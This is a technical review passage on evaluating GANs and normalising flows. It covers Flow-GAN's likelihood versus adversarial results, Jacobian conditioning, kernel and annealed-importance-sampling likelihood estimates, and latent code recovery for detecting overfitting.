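Grover and colleagues measured sample quality with the Inception Score on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they used the MODE score, a variant that also compares the proportions of the generated labels with those in the training set. Higher is better for both. They reported the MNIST likelihoods in nats for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which are shown in the table after conversion to bits per dimension.

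| Dataset | Objective | Test score, bits per dimension | Sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hybrid, $\lambda = 1$ | 4.21 | 3.90 |
| MNIST | Likelihood | 1.86 (−3,334.56 nats) | 7.42 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 5.05 (−1,604.09 nats) | 9.24 |
| MNIST | Hybrid, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.85 (−3,342.95 nats) | 9.37 |

The likelihood-trained flow is a fair baseline, since its 3.54 is close to the 3.49 that Kingma and Dhariwal list for Real NVP on CIFAR-10. The adversarial version has nearly twice its Inception Score but assigns test images lower likelihood than a uniform distribution does, which scores 8. The hybrid scores between the two on CIFAR-10 and beats both on MNIST. Grover and colleagues suggest that on MNIST the adversarial term discouraged overfitting while the likelihood term stabilised the adversarial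 training.

The two scores in a row may not come from the same version of the network. The likelihood comes from the saved version with the best validation likelihood, while the sample score is the highest that Grover and colleagues saw at any time during training. For MNIST, they also give the exact likelihoods of the versions with the best MODE scores, to check two approximate likelihood estimators. For these versions, the adversarial model's negative log-likelihood is 26,350 nats, or about 56 bits per dimension instead of 5. The hybrid scores −3,122 nats, slightly worse than the −3,288 for likelihood training. The hybrid therefore wins on both measures only if a different version is chosen for each. Its published lead in likelihood is also only 8.4 nats per image, or 0.015 bits per dimension, and has no error bar.

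Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues noticed the same mismatch on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020). The adversarial model's CIFAR-10 curve is plotted on an axis from a thousand to a million bits per dimension, so the 8.53 probably comes from very early in training, when the samples were still poor. The adversarial model with an Inception Score of 5.76 must have had a much worse likelihood than the table suggests.

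Grover and colleagues also compared the adversarial model with a noisy version of the memorising baseline, which places an identical Gaussian around every training image. On both datasets, there was a range of widths at which this mixture beat the adversarial model that produced the best samples, both on held-out likelihood and on sample score. One such width on CIFAR-10 was 0.07, or about 18 pixel levels, which is wide enough to give new photographs a reasonable density. If a new image differs from the nearest stored one by 30 levels per value, it scores about 7.5 bits per dimension, compared with about 650 when the Gaussians are only one level wide.

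A model can get a high Inception Score by copying its training images, so the likelihood result is more informative. A model built only from the training images and a single noise width assigned higher likelihood to new photographs than the adversarially trained flow did. A good sample score combined with a better likelihood than a GAN's is therefore not evidence of generalisation.

The mixture argument from Theis and colleagues also makes the hybrid's worse likelihood on CIFAR-10 look less inevitable. The hybrid scores 0.67 bits per dimension worse than the likelihood-trained flow, or about 2,060 bits per image. A mixture that drew 1% of its samples from the likelihood-trained flow and 99% from the adversarial one would score at most 3.542 bits per dimension, and almost all of its samples would have the adversarial flow's quality. The two goals are therefore compatible in principle, although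 a single small network was unable to meet both.

### Why memorisation can't explain the likelihoods

Memorisation would improve the training score while the validation score stalled or worsened. Grover and colleagues saw early signs of this in their likelihood-trained flows, where the two scores diverged as training continued. In the adversarial runs, both scores worsened together and stayed close. The model assigned less and less density to its training images, which rules out memorisation as the cause of its poor likelihood.

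The Wasserstein loss levelled off after relatively few steps, while the likelihood continued to worsen. This is compatible with Arjovsky and colleagues' finding that the loss tracks sample quality well, because sample quality and likelihood can change independently.

Grover and colleagues looked for the cause in the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes to the code affect the image. Its singular values are the factors by which the generator stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. If these factors differ enormously, the matrix is ill-conditioned. A large change to the code in the most compressed directions then hardly changes the image, so the samples lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

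A single direction is enough to show why this ruins the likelihood. Suppose that real images deviate from the generator's surface by a distance $\delta$ in some direction, and that the generator stretches that direction by a factor $s$. To reach a real image, the code has to move by $\delta/s$. With Gaussian codes, the contribution to the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\log s + \frac{\delta^2}{2s^2}.$$

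This is smallest at $s = \delta$, so maximum likelihood matches the generator's stretch to the spread of the data. If $s$ is a hundred times too small, the first term falls by 4.6 nats but the second rises by about 5,000. On MNIST, the error in that one direction would add more than 9 bits per dimension to the score. A Wasserstein critic can barely detect the same error, because its outputs for two images $\delta$ apart can differ by at most $\delta$.

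The logarithm of the Jacobian's determinant is the sum of the logarithms of all the singular values, so it summarises the stretch across all directions. Dividing it by the number of pixel values and exponentiating gives the typical stretch per direction. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, one pixel level is about 0.004.

| Objective | MNIST log-determinant | MNIST typical stretch | CIFAR-10 log-determinant | CIFAR-10 typical stretch |
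|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −4,170 | 0.0049 | −12,819 | 0.015 |
| Hybrid | −5,184 | 0.0013 | −14,730 | 0.0083 |
| Adversarial | −15,588 | 0.0000000023 | −21,848 | 0.00082 |

On MNIST, moving one unit in the adversarial model's latent space typically changes the image by less than a millionth of a pixel level. The likelihood term in the hybrid objective prevents most of this compression.

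Grover and colleagues also found this compression in ordinary convolutional generators whose codes were as large as the images. The singular values again shifted towards tiny values, with both the Wasserstein distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) had already proved that a standard generator's output lies on surfaces with no more dimensions than its code. The invertible generators could have filled the whole space, but adversarial training put little pressure on them to do so.

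### Thin surfaces and missing categories

The ill-conditioned Jacobian does not establish mode collapse, though Grover and colleagues interpret it as a sign of it. A generator could produce every digit in every handwriting style and still have a badly conditioned Jacobian because it omits faint pixel noise. It could also omit the digit 8 altogether and have a well-conditioned Jacobian at every point sampled.

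Some evidence links poor conditioning in a GAN's generator to missing digits in its samples. In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, Odena, Buckman and colleagues (2018) trained ten GANs on MNIST that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured each generator's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest squared singular value. It rose quickly in every run, then stayed high or kept rising in about half the runs and fell back in the others. They drew 360 samples from each generator and counted the digit it produced least often. The badly conditioned generators often produced none of that digit, and the correlation between the logarithm of the condition number and the count was −0.86.

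A correlation across ten runs on one simple dataset is weak evidence, so Odena and colleagues also tried controlling the conditioning directly. They added a penalty that keeps the ratio of the change in the image to the change in the code that caused it within fixed limits. On CIFAR-10, nine out of ten runs with the penalty were well conditioned and scored well. The tenth still had a high condition number and scored badly. The penalty improved the average run but not the best one, so it seems to prevent failures without making a successful GAN better.

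These were ordinary GANs, for which the condition number describes only directions along the generator's surface. In Flow-GAN, the singular values also cover directions away from the surface. Uneven stretching along the surface could plausibly squeeze a whole digit into a tiny region of codes, but thinness in the directions away from it need not do so.

### Real NVP on celebrity faces

Danihelka and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 32-by-32 celebrity faces. They trained each of their three flows, Real NVPs with 7, 13 and 19 coupling layers, both for likelihood and as a Wasserstein GAN. The GAN samples looked more coherent as whole faces. The difference was greatest for the shallowest network, which produced only locally plausible patches when trained for likelihood.

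Adversarial training again worsened the likelihoods, giving real faces a lower density than a uniform distribution would. The training and validation curves overlapped throughout, and every validation image scored poorly, so outliers did not cause the result. Training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead produced near-infinite negative log-likelihoods.

Danihelka and colleagues then used each version of the deepest network to score its own samples. The likelihood-trained version averaged 4.35 bits per dimension, close to its 4.27 on validation images, while the adversarial version averaged −1.12. A model's average score on its own samples is its entropy. Real images with uniform noise one level wide can't have an entropy below zero, since the noise alone has an entropy of zero. The adversarial generator's distribution is therefore more concentrated than the noise in its training images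 allows. The determinants from Flow-GAN similarly imply an entropy of about −0.2 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10.

A flow also gives the exact code for each real face. If the generator's distribution matched the data, these codes would look like standard Gaussian noise, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Danihelka and colleagues report the first two values of each validation image's code.

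| Training | First value: mean | First value: standard deviation | Second value: mean | Second value: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.02 | 3.95 | 1.62 | 8.96 |

The negative log-density of a Gaussian grows with the square of the distance from its centre. In the adversarial model, the code's second value alone adds an average of about 41 nats per image, compared with 0.5 nats for a code drawn from the Gaussian. The generator could produce real faces exactly, but only from codes it will almost never draw.

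Replacing half of each face's code with fresh noise led to the same conclusion. The resulting pictures looked like the network's ordinary samples when it had been trained by likelihood, but not when it had been trained adversarially. They should have looked like ordinary samples in both cases if real and generated faces had similarly distributed codes.

### A critic that found overfitting

Danihelka and colleagues tested whether the overlapping curves meant that the adversarial generators hadn't overfitted at all. They used an independent critic, whose gradients never reach the generator, and trained it to give high outputs to validation images and low outputs to generated ones. The difference between its average outputs on a set of real images and on generated images approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two, up to a constant factor. Every independent critic had the same architecture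 and weight limit, so that the distances would be comparable across experiments.

To detect overfitting, they used the critic to measure how far the generated images were from the training images and from the test images, neither of which it had learned from. A generator that hadn't overfitted should be equally far from both sets. With either training objective, the generated images were much closer to the training images than to the test images. The validation distance was slightly larger than the test distance, as one would expect when the critic has learned to recognise specific validation images.

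This is compatible with the overlapping likelihood curves because the two tests are sensitive to different things. In the adversarial models, tiny deviations from a thin surface dominate the likelihood, and these are about as bad for training images as for validation images. A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension would be a clear sign of overfitting in an ordinary flow, but it is too small to notice when both scores are in the thousands. The critic hardly responds to such small deviations and can detect larger differences in content. The overlapping curves in Flow-GAN therefore rule out memorisation as the cause of the bad likelihoods, but they don't rule out overfitting, or even copying. If a generator reproduced a training photograph with every pixel value off by one level, and varied the copy by only a hundredth of a level, that photograph would score about 7,200 bits per dimension.

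The critic also helped compare models, ranking the likelihood-trained generators correctly by depth. The shallowest and deepest adversarial generators were about equally far from the validation set, and Danihelka and colleagues found that the critic used in training strongly influenced the result. They also warn that an adversarial generator's distance from the validation set can slowly grow during training, which makes visual checks of the samples misleading.

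A critic can only detect differences that its architecture lets it represent, and a smaller distance to the training set doesn't show whether any particular sample is a copy. Danihelka and colleagues present the gaps as curves from individual runs, which are better evidence that the generators overfitted than of how much they overfitted. Gulrajani and colleagues later developed the independent critic into a benchmark.

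### How much weight the likelihoods can bear

A very poor likelihood can come from errors too small to see. Suppose a generator produced exactly the right images in the right proportions, but replaced the uniform noise in the data with Gaussian noise centred in each pixel's cell, with a standard deviation of 0.01 pixel levels. Its samples would be perfect once rounded down to whole pixel levels, yet its held-out score would be about 600 bits per dimension. With a standard deviation of 0.001 levels, the score would be about 60,000. Scores in the thousands therefore don't measure how many kinds of face or object a generator omits. The codes inferred from the celebrity faces don't resolve this either, because invisible deviations can also push a code far from the centre.

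Arjovsky and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two distributions concentrated on low-dimensional surfaces can be infinite however close together they lie, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks as they get closer. Whether the adversarial model has failed or nearly succeeded therefore depends on which measure is used. Its failure under KL matters for lossless compression but may not matter for generating pictures.

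Some of these likelihoods may also be numerically unreliable. When Behrmann and colleagues repeated the Flow-GAN experiment with a version of Glow, adversarial training alone often produced infinite bits per dimension within a few hundred steps. The network was no longer invertible in practice, even at its own training images, so its computed densities were invalid.

Numerical failure and ill-conditioning don't fully explain the scores. Behrmann and colleagues also trained a smaller, more stable network that reconstructed images without errors and had low condition numbers, and it still gave real images enormous scores. A low condition number means only that the generator stretches all directions by similar factors, not that those factors match the spread of the data or that the surface lies in the right place. Behrmann and colleagues leave the scores unexplained and doubt whether one should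 interpret a hybrid's bits per dimension like those of a likelihood-trained flow.

The benefit of the hybrid objective has held up better. In the same rerun, training with a small likelihood term gave about 4 bits per dimension, compared with 3.77 under pure likelihood training, and improved FID from 790 to 420, although both FIDs are very poor. Danihelka and colleagues also combined the objectives in their shallowest network and got more coherent faces with only a slightly worse likelihood. *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows* (2023) instead computes the generator's density during adversarial training, using a network with fewer constraints than a standard flow.

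These experiments all used small images and flows that are now far out of date. Real NVP scores 3.98 bits per dimension on 64-by-64 ImageNet, compared with 2.99 for TARFlow, the flow by Zhai and colleagues. Chen and colleagues now get competitive ImageNet samples at up to 256 by 256 pixels from a flow trained with a likelihood objective throughout, so the poor samples from likelihood training were largely a limitation of the older networks. Adversarial training has also improved. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an FID of 1.94 on 256-by-256 ImageNet with a single pass through a 112-layer generator. Despite the name, that generator isn't an invertible network with a computable density, so it can't be used to repeat the comparison.

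The gap in sample quality between the two objectives is therefore mostly of historical interest, but the gap in likelihood probably still matters, because a critic with a limited slope is insensitive to tiny deviations whatever generator it trains. Training a modern flow adversarially would test this directly, provided the experimenters measured sample quality and likelihood on the same checkpoint and checked that it was still invertible.

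## Estimating a GAN's likelihood after training

Most GANs have no ordinary density over images, because their codes have fewer dimensions than the images, so their outputs lie on a surface with no volume. The generator maps each code to a single image, so the density given that code is infinite at that image and zero everywhere else. To score a trained GAN on held-out images, researchers first have to replace it with a slightly different model.

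### Adding noise to the output

The replacement adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Write $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from code $z$, and $p(z)$ for the distribution of codes. The density of the noisy model at an image $x$ is

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(z)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,G(z),\,\sigma^2 I)\,dz.$$

Every image now has a density above zero, and images close to something the generator often produces have a high one.

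The score is for the GAN with noise added to its output, not for the GAN alone. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the noise level with the best likelihood is typically around 0.1 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. That is about 26 pixel levels, enough to make the samples visibly grainy, so papers usually print samples without the noise, which means the printed samples come from a different model than the one scored.

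The choice of $\sigma$ has a large effect. Take a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, and suppose that the closest image the generator can produce is off by 0.1 per pixel (root mean square). For that code, the log-density is

$$-\frac{784}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{784 \times 0.1^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is 693 nats at $\sigma = 0.1$, 443 at 0.2 and only 60 at 0.05. The best $\sigma$ equals the typical error, so experimenters tune it on validation images. The resulting score mostly reflects how closely the generator can match a new image pixel by pixel.

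### Kernel density estimates

The integral has no formula, so it has to be estimated. The simplest way is to draw $K$ random codes, generate an image from each, centre a Gaussian on every generated image and average their densities at the test image:

$$\hat{p}_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(x;\,G(z_k),\,\sigma^2 I).$$

This is a kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and Cho, 2013) shows that its logarithm is too low on average but approaches the true value as $K$ grows.

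In practice, $K$ can't be made nearly large enough. Suppose that a generated image matches the test image only if each number in its code is right to within about a tenth of its range. A random code of 10 numbers then produces a match about once in $10^{10}$ attempts, and a code of 50 numbers about once in $10^{50}$. With the customary 10,000 samples, the estimate therefore depends on how far the test image is from the closest of 10,000 images that don't match it. Theis and colleagues tried the method on a Gaussian fitted to 6-by-6 patches of CIFAR-10 photographs, for which the true log-likelihood is known. Even for such tiny images, getting close to the true value would take an infeasible number of samples.

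Theis and colleagues showed that the Parzen estimate, besides being inaccurate, doesn't rank models correctly. The table gives some of the Parzen scores they list for MNIST. A moment matching network is a generator trained without a discriminator to match statistics of its samples to those of real images.

| Source of the samples | Parzen score (nats, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Moment matching network | 147 |
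| Diffusion model | 220 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment matching network with an autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means | 313 |

The top-scoring model only draws samples from a fixed list of 10,000 average images, which Theis and colleagues made by summarising the training set with k-means, a clustering method. Like the memorising baseline, this list has a true log-likelihood of minus infinity. It scores well because k-means places its averages so that every image is close to one of them in squared distance, and the Parzen score depends on almost the same quantity. A blurred average of many similar digits is usually closer to a new digit than another real digit is. The score can therefore favour a generator that replays a compressed training set over one that samples from the true distribution.

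Kernel estimates are still used. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) describes them as the de facto standard for evaluating generative models and computes them with a kernel of standard deviation 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that standard deviation equals the full range from black to white.

### Annealed importance sampling

Random guessing fails because the codes that lead to a given image occupy a tiny part of the space of codes. Wu, Burda and colleagues, in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, search for them gradually with annealed importance sampling. For a test image $x$, they define a sequence of unnormalised distributions over codes,

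$$f_t(z) = p(z)\,p_\sigma(x \mid z)^{\beta_t},$$

where $p_\sigma(x \mid z)$ is the noise density around $G(z)$ and $\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1. At $\beta = 0$ the image has no influence. At $\beta = 1$ the distribution is concentrated on codes that could have produced it.

Each chain starts from a random code with a weight of 1. At every step, the program raises $\beta$ slightly and multiplies the weight by $p_\sigma(x \mid z)^{\beta_t - \beta_{t-1}}$. It then moves the code using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-guided random search that leaves the current distribution unchanged. The final weight, averaged over several chains, is an unbiased estimate of $p_\sigma(x)$. A kernel estimate is the special case with no intermediate steps.

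The logarithm of the estimate is again too low on average. The probability that it exceeds the true value by $b$ nats or more is at most $e^{-b}$, so an overestimate of 10 nats or more happens less than once in 20,000 runs. If two such methods disagree about a model, the higher estimate is therefore almost certainly the better one.

A low estimate is harder to interpret, since either the model or the search might be bad. Bidirectional Monte Carlo distinguishes these cases for images that the noisy model itself generated. The experimenter knows the code that produced such an image, and that code is an exact draw from the distribution at $\beta = 1$. Running the procedure backwards from that code gives an unbiased estimate of $1/p_\sigma(x)$, and hence an upper bound on the log-likelihood. The true log-likelihood lies between the forward and backward estimates, apart from random error.

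Wu and colleagues used 16 chains of 10,000 steps with ten gradient evaluations per step, or 1.6 million evaluations per image, compared with one pass for a flow. The gap between the two bounds was below 2 nats for five of their six models and about 10 nats for a GAN with a 50-number code. Strictly, this validates the method only on generated images. Real images lie further from the generator's surface, so their codes could be harder to find.

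### A small gap and a poor fit

Wu and colleagues trained GANs, moment matching networks and variational autoencoders (VAEs) on MNIST, using the same two network sizes for each. The number in each name below is the code length. All scores are in nats, and the kernel estimates used a million samples.

| Model | Annealed, test images | Annealed, training images | Train–test gap | Kernel, test images |
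|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 1,299 | 307 | 351 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 648 | 21 | 300 |
| Moment matching-50 | 593 | 607 | 14 | 277 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 791 | 86 | 409 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 347 | 18 | 260 |
| Moment matching-10 | 347 | 359 | 12 | 263 |

The kernel estimates are hundreds of nats too low for the larger models and rank VAE-10 above VAE-50, although VAE-50 is actually 286 nats better. They can also mislead someone deciding when to stop training. One moment matching network was still improving after 10,000 passes over the data, although its kernel estimate had levelled off.

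GAN-50 has a small train–test gap because it fits both sets badly. The gap of 21 nats is within the sampling error of the two averages, and the training and test curves were almost identical throughout training. But GAN-50 assigns its own training images a lower density than VAE-50 assigns to unseen digits. VAE-50 overfits much more and is still 364 nats better on test images, so judging generalisation by the gap alone would wrongly favour GAN-50.

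Wu and colleagues conclude that GAN-50 wasn't simply memorising its training data. The scores support this conclusion for wholesale memorisation. With noise of 0.1, a generator that replayed all 50,000 training digits would score about 1,074 nats on them, far above GAN-50's 648. But copying only 100 digits would raise the average training score by less than one nat.

The GAN seems to fit poorly because it missed particular ways of writing some digits. The codes found by the annealing procedure did not reproduce some real digits, including training images. GAN-50 also generated digits in the wrong proportions, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples, but this doesn't explain the poor fit, because generating a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of each image of that digit by at most 2.3 nats.

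The annealed estimates also indicate that VAE-50's encoder was probably overfitting more than its generator. A VAE trains an encoder alongside the generator and uses it to compute a lower bound on the likelihood. For VAE-50, this bound began to fall after 200 passes over the data, which on its own would look like ordinary overfitting, but the annealed estimate held steady.

### Flow-GAN's check against exact likelihoods

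Grover and colleagues could test both estimators against the exact likelihoods of their three MNIST flows. For each flow, they used the saved weights with the best sample score. The table gives log-likelihoods in nats, so higher is better.

| Training objective | Exact | Annealed | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3,288 | 2,584 | 167 |
| Hybrid | 3,122 | 2,703 | 206 |
| Adversarial | −26,350 | 2,916 | 3 |

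Annealed importance sampling fully reverses the ranking by exact likelihood. The kernel estimate puts the hybrid first and the adversarial model last. Grover and colleagues blame the assumption of Gaussian noise, which doesn't hold for GANs, and conclude that such estimates can be misleading. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) also calls this assumption the key drawback of the annealed method.

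However, the exact and annealed columns describe different models, so a reversal doesn't have to mean that the annealing went wrong. An adversarial flow whose stretch $s$ in one direction is a hundred times smaller than the deviation $\delta$ of real images loses about 5,000 nats in that direction. Adding noise in effect replaces $s^2$ with $s^2 + \sigma^2$, so noise with $\sigma = \delta$ removes almost all of that penalty. The same noise worsens the score of a likelihood-trained flow with $s = \delta$ by about 0.1 nats, so the noise alone could cause the reversal.

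We can't tell from these scores alone how much of the discrepancy comes from the noise and how much from a failed search through codes of 784 numbers. Running bidirectional Monte Carlo on each flow's noisy samples would help separate the two.

Wu and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, that the evaluation might be unfair to GANs because only the VAEs were trained with the kind of noise it assumed. They therefore chose the best $\sigma$ separately for each image, which gives an upper limit on the score under any Gaussian or heavier-tailed noise that is the same in all directions. GAN-50 gained 79 nats on validation images, far short of the 364 it needed to catch up. But noise can also vary between pixels, and a VAE that learned a separate variance for each pixel scored at least 2,200 nats, partly because pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always black. That gain of more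 than 1,200 nats is much larger than the difference between the two training methods, and nobody knows how much of it a GAN could share.

Grover and colleagues are right that a noisy score doesn't estimate the generator's own density. But it may be more useful for studying overfitting, because noise of a few pixel levels or more masks the invisible deviations that dominate an adversarial flow's exact score.

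### A curve instead of a single score

Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) call any single noise level "rather arbitrary" in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, and report results for all levels at once as a rate–distortion curve. The distortion is the squared error that remains when the generator reproduces an image from a code. The rate is the number of nats needed to specify the code precisely enough to achieve that error.

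Computing the rate-distortion curve takes about as much computation as one likelihood estimate. With squared error as the distortion, each intermediate distribution in an annealing run is proportional to $p(z)\exp(-\beta\|x - G(z)\|^2)$, which is the posterior over $z$ under Gaussian noise with variance $1/(2\beta)$. A single run therefore covers all the intermediate noise levels. The bidirectional gap was at most 3.7 nats for the GANs tested.

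On CIFAR-10, four kinds of GAN had nearly identical rate-distortion curves when their codes had the same length. Longer codes lowered distortion at high rates without raising it at low rates. In VAEs, longer codes did raise distortion at low rates, presumably because more of the random codes produced garbage images.

The curves also detect the mixture that held-out likelihood misses, in which 99% of a model's samples are bad. When Huang, Makhzani and colleagues altered a VAE in this way, its likelihood and the high-rate end of its curve barely changed, but its distortion at low rates rose sharply. Blurring the VAE's output, however, improved the low-rate end, because blurry images have a smaller squared error on average. The curve removes the need to choose $\sigma$, but it still favours blur, as squared error does.

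### Beyond small images

In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) applied annealed importance sampling to much larger networks, including StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN on ImageNet. To reduce the computation, they ran 4 chains of 500 steps per image, an eightieth of the computation Wu and colleagues used. They checked on CIFAR-10 that the estimates for most images levelled off within 500 steps. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than a two-sided bound, because estimates also level off when chains are stuck in the wrong region.

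On CIFAR-10, a version of BigGAN scored 6.68 bits per dimension and StyleGAN-XL scored 7.27, while the flow model Glow scored 3.35. Most of the gap between the GANs' scores and Glow's comes from the noise model. For StyleGAN-XL, the noise had a standard deviation of about 34 pixel levels, so even a perfect reproduction of every test image couldn't have scored below 6.4.

Friedman and Weiss defend the noise model for comparing GANs with one another. But their CIFAR-10 scores rank BigGAN above StyleGAN-XL, even though StyleGAN-XL has the better FID (1.88 against 8.7). Pixel error seems to explain the reversal. Friedman and Weiss set the noise variance to each GAN's average squared error on training images, and that error alone implies 6.56 bits for BigGAN and 7.15 for StyleGAN-XL. Everything else accounts for only about 0.12 bits of either score, so the comparison gives little evidence about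 which GAN has the better distribution.

Like flows, these GANs could give unrelated images a higher likelihood than real images of the kind they were trained on. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of herons gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than it gave new heron photographs.

For every GAN tested, the average likelihood of the training images fell outside the range of averages for sets of the GAN's own samples. If a GAN had mostly reproduced its training images, their average should have fallen within that range. This is evidence against widespread copying, but it does not rule out occasional copies, which would not have changed the averages noticeably.

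A more recent approach avoids estimating either model's density. Comparing two generators $q_A$ and $q_B$ on held-out images from $p$ requires only the average of $\log q_A(x)/q_B(x)$. A classifier trained to separate samples from the two generators can estimate this log ratio, which should equal its log-odds at each image. But a classifier can separate clearly different samples even when its log-odds are badly wrong, and the held-out images may resemble neither generator's output. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) adds real images to the training of such estimators, which usually reduced the error.

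They also prove how little a finite test set can guarantee. Suppose that a confidence interval for the average has to be valid for every possible data distribution. With $N$ held-out images, its width is then, with high probability, at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_A) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_B) - 2\log N,$$

even if both densities are known exactly. With 10,000 images the last term is only 18 nats, while the divergences may run to hundreds. The problem is that a rare kind of image, absent from the test set, could have an enormous ratio. Ordinary error bars are narrower because they assume there are no such images.

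This method can't yet score large GANs. Its only image experiment used MNIST digits reduced to 14 numbers each. The theory also requires finite divergences, but the surfaces that two GANs with short codes generate hardly overlap with each other or with the data, so the ratio is undefined unless one adds noise again.

### When the estimate is worth making

The best use of an annealed estimate is to compare one GAN's scores on training and held-out images, with the same $\sigma$ and the same number of steps for both. This cancels much of the effect of choosing the noise arbitrarily. The code should be short enough for bidirectional Monte Carlo to give tight bounds, because a train–test gap smaller than the gap between those bounds is uninformative. For GAN-50, the train–test gap was 21 nats and the gap between the bounds was 10 nats, which makes it hard to draw a firm conclusion.

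The estimate can also help compare GANs with similar codes, if pixel-level accuracy matters for the application and the noise levels are published with the scores. It doesn't justify the computation for ranking a GAN against a flow or choosing between GANs by how their samples look. Kernel estimates are much quicker, but they aren't worth making for images at all.

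## Finding the latent code of a given image

With an encoder, an evaluator can start from a real photograph instead of a generated sample and test whether any latent code makes the GAN reproduce it. If no code comes close to reproducing a held-out photograph, the GAN has failed to capture part of the image distribution. Reproduction can also reveal overfitting, because a generator that has memorised its training images should reproduce them more accurately than unseen ones.

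This test is useless for flows because encoding and then decoding returns any image exactly, whether it is a training image, a held-out image or random noise. Only the probability of the code differs, and the likelihood already accounts for that. Autoregressive models have no compact code. The random draws behind a sample could serve instead, but there is one draw per pixel value, and each image with nonzero probability has some set of draws that produces it.

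A GAN's code is usually much shorter than the image, so most images have no exact code, and a failure to reproduce an image is informative. A standard GAN has no encoder, so finding the code requires a search or a network trained to predict it. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) notes that finding the code would be trivial if the generator had an explicit inverse, but such generators are hard to build for images.

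### Searching for a code

For a generator $G$ and a target image $y$, the search starts from some initial code and follows the gradient towards

$$z^*(y) = \arg\min_z \|\phi(G(z)) - \phi(y)\|^2.$$

If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the search compares pixels, but it can also compare a classifier's features. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, found that features gave no improvement or made the results worse, whereas Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, couldn't get good results from pixels alone. The recovery error is the squared pixel error that remains after the search.

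The search can get stuck in a local minimum, in which case a high error is not evidence about the generator. The standard check is to run the search on the GAN's own samples, for which a code with zero error certainly exists. For one of the GANs that Webster and colleagues tested, the search plausibly recovered only about two thirds of images, real or generated. Restarting from ten random codes raised this to at least 96%. But the search could not exactly recover any samples from a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, so they excluded networks like it from the analysis.

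The search can also fail when it has too much freedom. StyleGAN converts its random code into a list of 512 numbers and feeds the same list to 18 places in the generator. Abdal and colleagues got poor reconstructions when they searched for one list, so they let all 18 differ, which gave the search 9,216 numbers to adjust. A StyleGAN trained only on human faces could then reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The results below come from searches that started at the average face.

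| Target | Remaining loss (× 100,000) | Distance of the code from the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Human face | 0.31 | 30.7 |
| Face shifted 140 pixels to the right | 0.78 | 48.6 |
| Cat | 0.75 | 70.9 |
| Dog | 0.92 | 74.8 |
| Car | 1.39 | 82.5 |
| Painting | 3.53 | 103.6 |

This face GAN would not produce a cat from an ordinary random code, but this is not clear from the loss alone, which is about the same for cats as for an off-centre face. The codes for cats, however, are much further from the average face, and blending the codes of two non-face images brought out the contours of human faces.

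Even a search over the original codes can end somewhere that random sampling never reaches. A code of 512 standard Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6. At a length of 40, the density is lower by a factor of $e^{544}$. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey, describes penalties that keep the code within the latent distribution. For Gaussian codes, a natural choice is to minimise

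$$\frac{\|G(z) - y\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2},$$

which gives the most probable code under the noise model used for likelihood estimates. But a code of normal length may still belong to a tiny region. If a GAN produces glasses from only a billionth of its codes, a good search could find them, although the GAN would almost never generate a face with glasses. A successful search therefore establishes that an image is possible, not that the GAN generates such images at a reasonable rate.

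### Training an encoder afterwards or jointly

A trained encoder replaces the search with a single pass through a network. The simplest way to get one is to freeze the GAN, generate many images and train a network to predict the code behind each. Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, call this a latent regressor and point out that it is never trained on real images. On MNIST, where the generated digits were nearly perfect, this made no difference to how useful the codes were for classification. It matters most when the GAN fails to generate some kinds of image in the data, because the encoder has then not been trained on the images that the evaluator most wants to test.

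Encoders can also train on real photographs. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes a method in which the encoder maps a photograph to a code, the generator turns the code back into an image, and the discriminator checks that the result is realistic. This helps with photo editing but is risky for measuring overfitting. If the encoder trains on the same photographs as the GAN, it may overfit and create a gap between training and held-out images that the generator did not cause. A latent regressor avoids this problem unless the GAN's samples include copies of training images.

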